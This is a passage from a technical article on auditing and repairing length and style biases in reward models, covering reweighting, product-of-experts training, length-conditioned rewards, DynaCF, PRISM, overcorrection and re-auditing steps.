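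Each original pair yields 14 new ones, but most are too easy to teach the model much. Liu and colleagues therefore took a random half of the new pairs and kept only the pairs on which an ordinary reward model was off by at least 0.2 in probability. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. When the reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the average length of the chosen responses fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the method effective.

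The main drawback is that the training set has 2.4 million examples instead of 700,000. Accuracy on reasoning questions also fell, from 94.6% to 90.6%.

A model trained on the new pairs can still rely on the artifact. It could rank every new pair that isn't a tie correctly by scoring the on-topic response higher, and still score the longer of two on-topic responses higher. The shorter outputs suggest that this mostly didn't happen, but an auditor should check it on pairs where both responses are on topic.

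### Removing or reweighting examples

In the invented length audit, the longer response won 620 of 1,000 pairs. Deleting every pair that the length rule gets right would leave 380 pairs in which the shorter response always wins, so picking the shorter response would become a perfect shortcut. The developer should instead delete 240 of the 620 at random, which leaves 760 pairs, half of them won by the longer response.

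Reweighting wastes less data. If each of the 620 pairs gets a weight of 380/620, or 0.61, the two groups have equal total weight and every pair stays. The effective sample size is 942 pairs by a standard measure, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each pair.

Both methods treat all 620 pairs alike. In some, the longer response may have won because it included a step the other left out, and those pairs lose as much influence as the ones with padding. Pruning TruthfulQA had a similar side effect, removing nearly all the politics questions.

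A filter also can't remove artifacts that its baseline can't detect, so a length filter would miss a preference for length that reverses with the type of prompt. Weighting can't make up for missing examples, such as the harmful refusals that WildGuardMix lacks, so the developer has to collect or write them.

### Training alongside a biased model

A product of experts changes the influence of each pair during training. It combines the main reward model with a biased model, which might see only the lengths. Let m be the main model's margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and let b be the biased model's. Separately, the two models would give the chosen response probabilities of σ(m) and σ(b). The product of experts multiplies their probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

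P = σ(m)σ(b) / [σ(m)σ(b) + (1 − σ(m))(1 − σ(b))]

Since σ(z)/(1 − σ(z)) = e^z, dividing the top and bottom by (1 − σ(m))(1 − σ(b)) gives

P = e^(m+b) / (e^(m+b) + 1) = σ(m + b)

The loss for the pair is therefore −log σ(m + b). Its gradient with respect to m has size 1 − σ(m + b), which is how strongly the pair pushes the main model to widen its margin. The table gives this value at the start of training, when m is 0.

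| Biased model's probability for the chosen response | Push in ordinary training | Push in a product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the length audit, the biased model gives the longer response a probability of 0.62. With ordinary training, the 620 pairs where the longer response won push the main model towards length with a total of 310, and the other 380 push against it with a total of 190. With the product of experts, the totals are 620 × 0.38 and 380 × 0.62, which both equal 235.6, so the main model starts with no net push towards length. After training, the developer discards the biased model and uses the main one.

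Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a product of experts to reduce length bias. Their biased model was a small language model that read the responses with random noise added to obscure the meaning, so they expected it to learn simple patterns such as length. In one experiment, training on an ordinary reward model made a language model's answers 34% longer, while training on the main model from the product of experts made them 14% longer. Human raters preferred the answers from the second kind of training 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

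The biased model probably learned more than length. When Shen and colleagues compared models of different sizes, its accuracy was always within one percentage point of the main model's. For the largest size, the biased model scored 66.7% and the main model 67.5%. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that the longer response is preferred only 58% of the time in a test set drawn from similar data. The method's main drawback is that if the biased model learns something about quality, training pushes the main model less to learn it.

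*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) applies what it calls product-of-experts training to SNLI, but the method is a form of reweighting. Each example gets a weight of about 1/c^1.5, where c is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label. The method therefore reduces the influence of examples that the hypothesis-only model confidently gets wrong, even though these best teach a model not to trust the cue. A true product of experts would give them more influence.

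Accuracy fell only slightly, from 89.3% to 89.1%, and agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. The paper gives that model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. Only 45.8% is consistent with the 45.0% agreement, because models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% would have to agree on at least 46.8% of the examples. Other hypothesis-only models reach about 70% on SNLI, so this one had missed most of the artifacts it was supposed to capture.

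### Giving length its own term

Length can be good evidence for some prompts and irrelevant for others. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the reward model learn the difference:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + g(x) × l(x, y)

Here q is a quality score and l is a length score. Training penalises any correlation between q and the number of tokens, and rewards correlation between l and the number of tokens. The weight g depends only on the prompt, so it can be large when the prompt asks for a detailed explanation and close to zero when it asks a simple factual question.

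On WebGPT, this raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.2%, while the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.51 to −0.02. But accuracy was lower than with ordinary training in three of four further tests on other datasets and base models. The extra parts add less than 1% to the time needed to score a response. The bigger drawback is that g learns from the same skewed labels as everything else, so it can bring back some of the unwanted preference for length.

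Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that six reward models kept the same preference in 85 to 92% of pairs when the prompt was replaced with an unrelated or empty one. To fix this, they added length instructions to the prompts in a preference dataset and trained a "response-conditioned" version of the Bradley-Terry model.

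Conditioning on the response means keeping it fixed while the prompt changes. A 150-word answer fits a request for "under 200 words" but not one for "under 100 words". Any reward that depends on the response alone cancels out between the two cases, so the model has to compare the length with the instruction. But reward that depends on the prompt alone no longer cancels, so each kind of instruction should appear with responses that follow it and responses that don't.

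Cai and colleagues report less length bias and better adherence to length instructions with their method. The main drawback is having to build the extra data, and the method works only for features that a prompt can specify.

### Penalising sensitivity to edits and known shortcuts

*DynaCF* gives less weight to pairs whose margin changes when fixed rules alter the formatting, wordiness or tone of the chosen response. For each pair it calculates

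s = average |m − m′| + μ × share of edits that flip the preference

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where m′ is the margin after an edit and μ sets the penalty for flips. If the edits change the margin by 0.3 on average and cause no flips, the pair gets a weight of 0.7. A change of 0.9 or more gives the minimum of 0.1, whether the margin falls from 1 to 0.1 or from 6 to 5.1. The method may therefore discount some pairs on which the model's preference is quite secure.

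The weights need to change as the model learns. On the benchmark RM-Bench, a 4-billion-parameter reward model scored 69.0% with ordinary training, 73.1% when *DynaCF* updated the weights throughout training, and only 66.4% with weights calculated once before training. Those fixed weights came from a reward model that hadn't yet learned any preferences, so the result doesn't show that all fixed weights are harmful. Updating the weights requires scoring the edited responses repeatedly during training, which is the method's main drawback.

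Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise several known shortcuts at once. Their method is called PRISM but has nothing to do with the PRISM dataset. In simplified form, its loss is

−log σ(m − λ₁K) + λ₂R

K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut features, such as length and flattery, and close to 0 when those features differ. Subtracting K puts more emphasis on pairs where the features can't help the model tell which response is better. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each feature, so it penalises the model when its scores follow any of them.

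The first of these changes is small, because the weight λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. At a margin of 0, it raises a pair's push from 0.5 to at most 0.525. The correlation penalty R may therefore account for most of the effect.

PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. One drawback is that GPT-4o has to rate the training responses for some of the features. A more serious problem is that those features include helpfulness. Penalising a reward model because its scores rise with helpfulness removes signal that most developers want.

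### Comparing the gains

The table also includes a repair that needs no retraining. *One Bias After Another* ran a reward model on short and wordy versions of correct answers, and took the average difference between the model's internal states for the two versions as a "length direction". The paper then removed that direction from the model's internal state before the model computed the final score.

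| Repair | Base model | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RM-Bench, hard (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Gemma-2-9B | 80.6 → 84.2 | – | – | – |
| PRISM | Llama-3-8B | 84.7 → 87.8 | – | – | – |
| PRISM | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 71.0 after | 46.9 after | – |
| DynaCF | Qwen3-4B | 83.2 → 85.5 | 69.0 → 73.1 | 41.3 → 50.0 | 63.5 → 66.1 |
| DynaCF | Qwen3-8B | 86.9 → 87.5 | 72.2 → 74.2 | 49.8 → 54.4 | 67.9 → 68.0 |
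| Removing the length direction | Five existing reward models | – | – | – | 70.1 → 69.3 |

Only the changes within a row are informative, because the scores of ordinary reward models can differ between papers by more than any gain in the table. Mao and colleagues' ordinary reward model, built on Llama-3-8B with RLHFlow data, scored 72% on RewardBench, while the one in Ye and colleagues' comparison scored 84.7% with the same base model and data collection.

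The hard comparisons in RM-Bench are the most relevant to shortcuts because the worse response has the more elaborate style. Guessing would score 50%, but the ordinary Qwen3-4B model scored 41.3%, so it often chose style over substance. DynaCF only raised its score to the level of guessing. With DynaCF, the model scored 91.1% on the easy comparisons, where the better response also has the more elaborate style, so style still strongly influenced its choices.

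### Overcorrection

A repair can also make a model undervalue useful detail. Bu and colleagues compared their method with length-balanced training data and with ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length and then discards the length score. The last column gives the average length of a language model's answers after training with each reward model, compared with 198 before that training.

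| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs (%) | Longer response chosen (%) | Shorter response chosen (%) | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 80.6 | 35.8 | 261 |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1 | 55.7 | 62.8 | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 54.9 | 61.0 | 206 |
| Prompt-dependent length | 63.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 228 |

Balancing the data reversed the bias. The reward model became more accurate when people had chosen the shorter response, and the language model's answers became more than a third shorter. GPT-4o rated them better than the ordinary model's answers in 25% of comparisons and worse in 45%. GPT-4o's ratings may favour longer answers, so these results probably overstate the harm.

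The drop in overall accuracy doesn't prove overcorrection either, because the test pairs contain the same skew as the training data, and a model that stops exploiting it should lose some points. Zhao and colleagues make this argument for their own method, which fits a curve to the relation between reward and length and then trains the reward model not to follow it. They also acknowledge that people may really prefer longer answers, in which case removing the whole correlation would be a mistake.

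The auditor can test for overcorrection by having people find pairs where the longer response adds something relevant and should win. If the repaired model does much worse on those pairs than the original model did, it has been overcorrected.

The right strength of a repair also varies between models. *One Bias After Another* tested whether reward models preferred confident wording more often when they had identified the right answer. Fully removing the directions linked to stated confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35. For sycophancy, the researchers found no setting that reduced agreement with users' wrong answers without a drawback, such as less agreement with their right ones.

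### Auditing again after the repair

The cue that a repair targeted is a poor test of whether the model still uses shortcuts. Ye and colleagues report that PRISM's scores have almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. But the training penalised correlations with length and sycophancy, so this result shows that the penalty worked on new examples but doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

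A second audit should therefore include slices that played no part in the repair:

1. Before the repair, set aside some slices and a set of test examples. If the repair uses length and lists, the reserved slices could be the openings, the source models, and length combined with the type of prompt.
2. Train baselines on the repaired data, using both the old slices and the reserved ones, and compare their scores with those on the original data. If a reserved slice has become more predictive, the repair has added a new artifact.
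3. Test the original and repaired models on the reserved examples. Report accuracy separately for those where the cue points to the right label and those where it points to the wrong one.
4. Repeat the editing test with a different editor or different rules, and include a neutral control.
5. Use the repaired model to select or train responses, then measure their length, style and quality.

Zhao and colleagues' results show why step 3 needs separate figures. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, their repair barely changed overall accuracy, from 70.1% to 69.8%. But accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the longer response was chosen, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where the shorter one was. The two figures don't have to become equal, since longer responses may be chosen partly on merit.

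Cai and colleagues' test design is useful for step 4. GPT-4o rewrites each test pair twice, making the chosen response longer in one version and shorter in the other while keeping the meaning similar. A model that always prefers the longer response would score 50% on the rewritten pairs, compared with 59.8% on the original test set.

Audits should test the model as well as the repaired data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on Skywork data that, according to the paper, has no explicit preference for length. The model's scores still had a correlation of 0.53 with length, though some of this may reflect better content rather than bias.

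Step 5 can reveal a dependence too weak to matter in ordinary tests, because training a language model on the reward amplifies it. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) varied how strongly a reward was corrected for length and then trained language models on it. The models' answers grew steadily longer or shorter, following whatever length dependence remained in the reward, and the strength of the correction determined which. An auditor should track answer length throughout training and test the reward model again if it steadily rises or falls.
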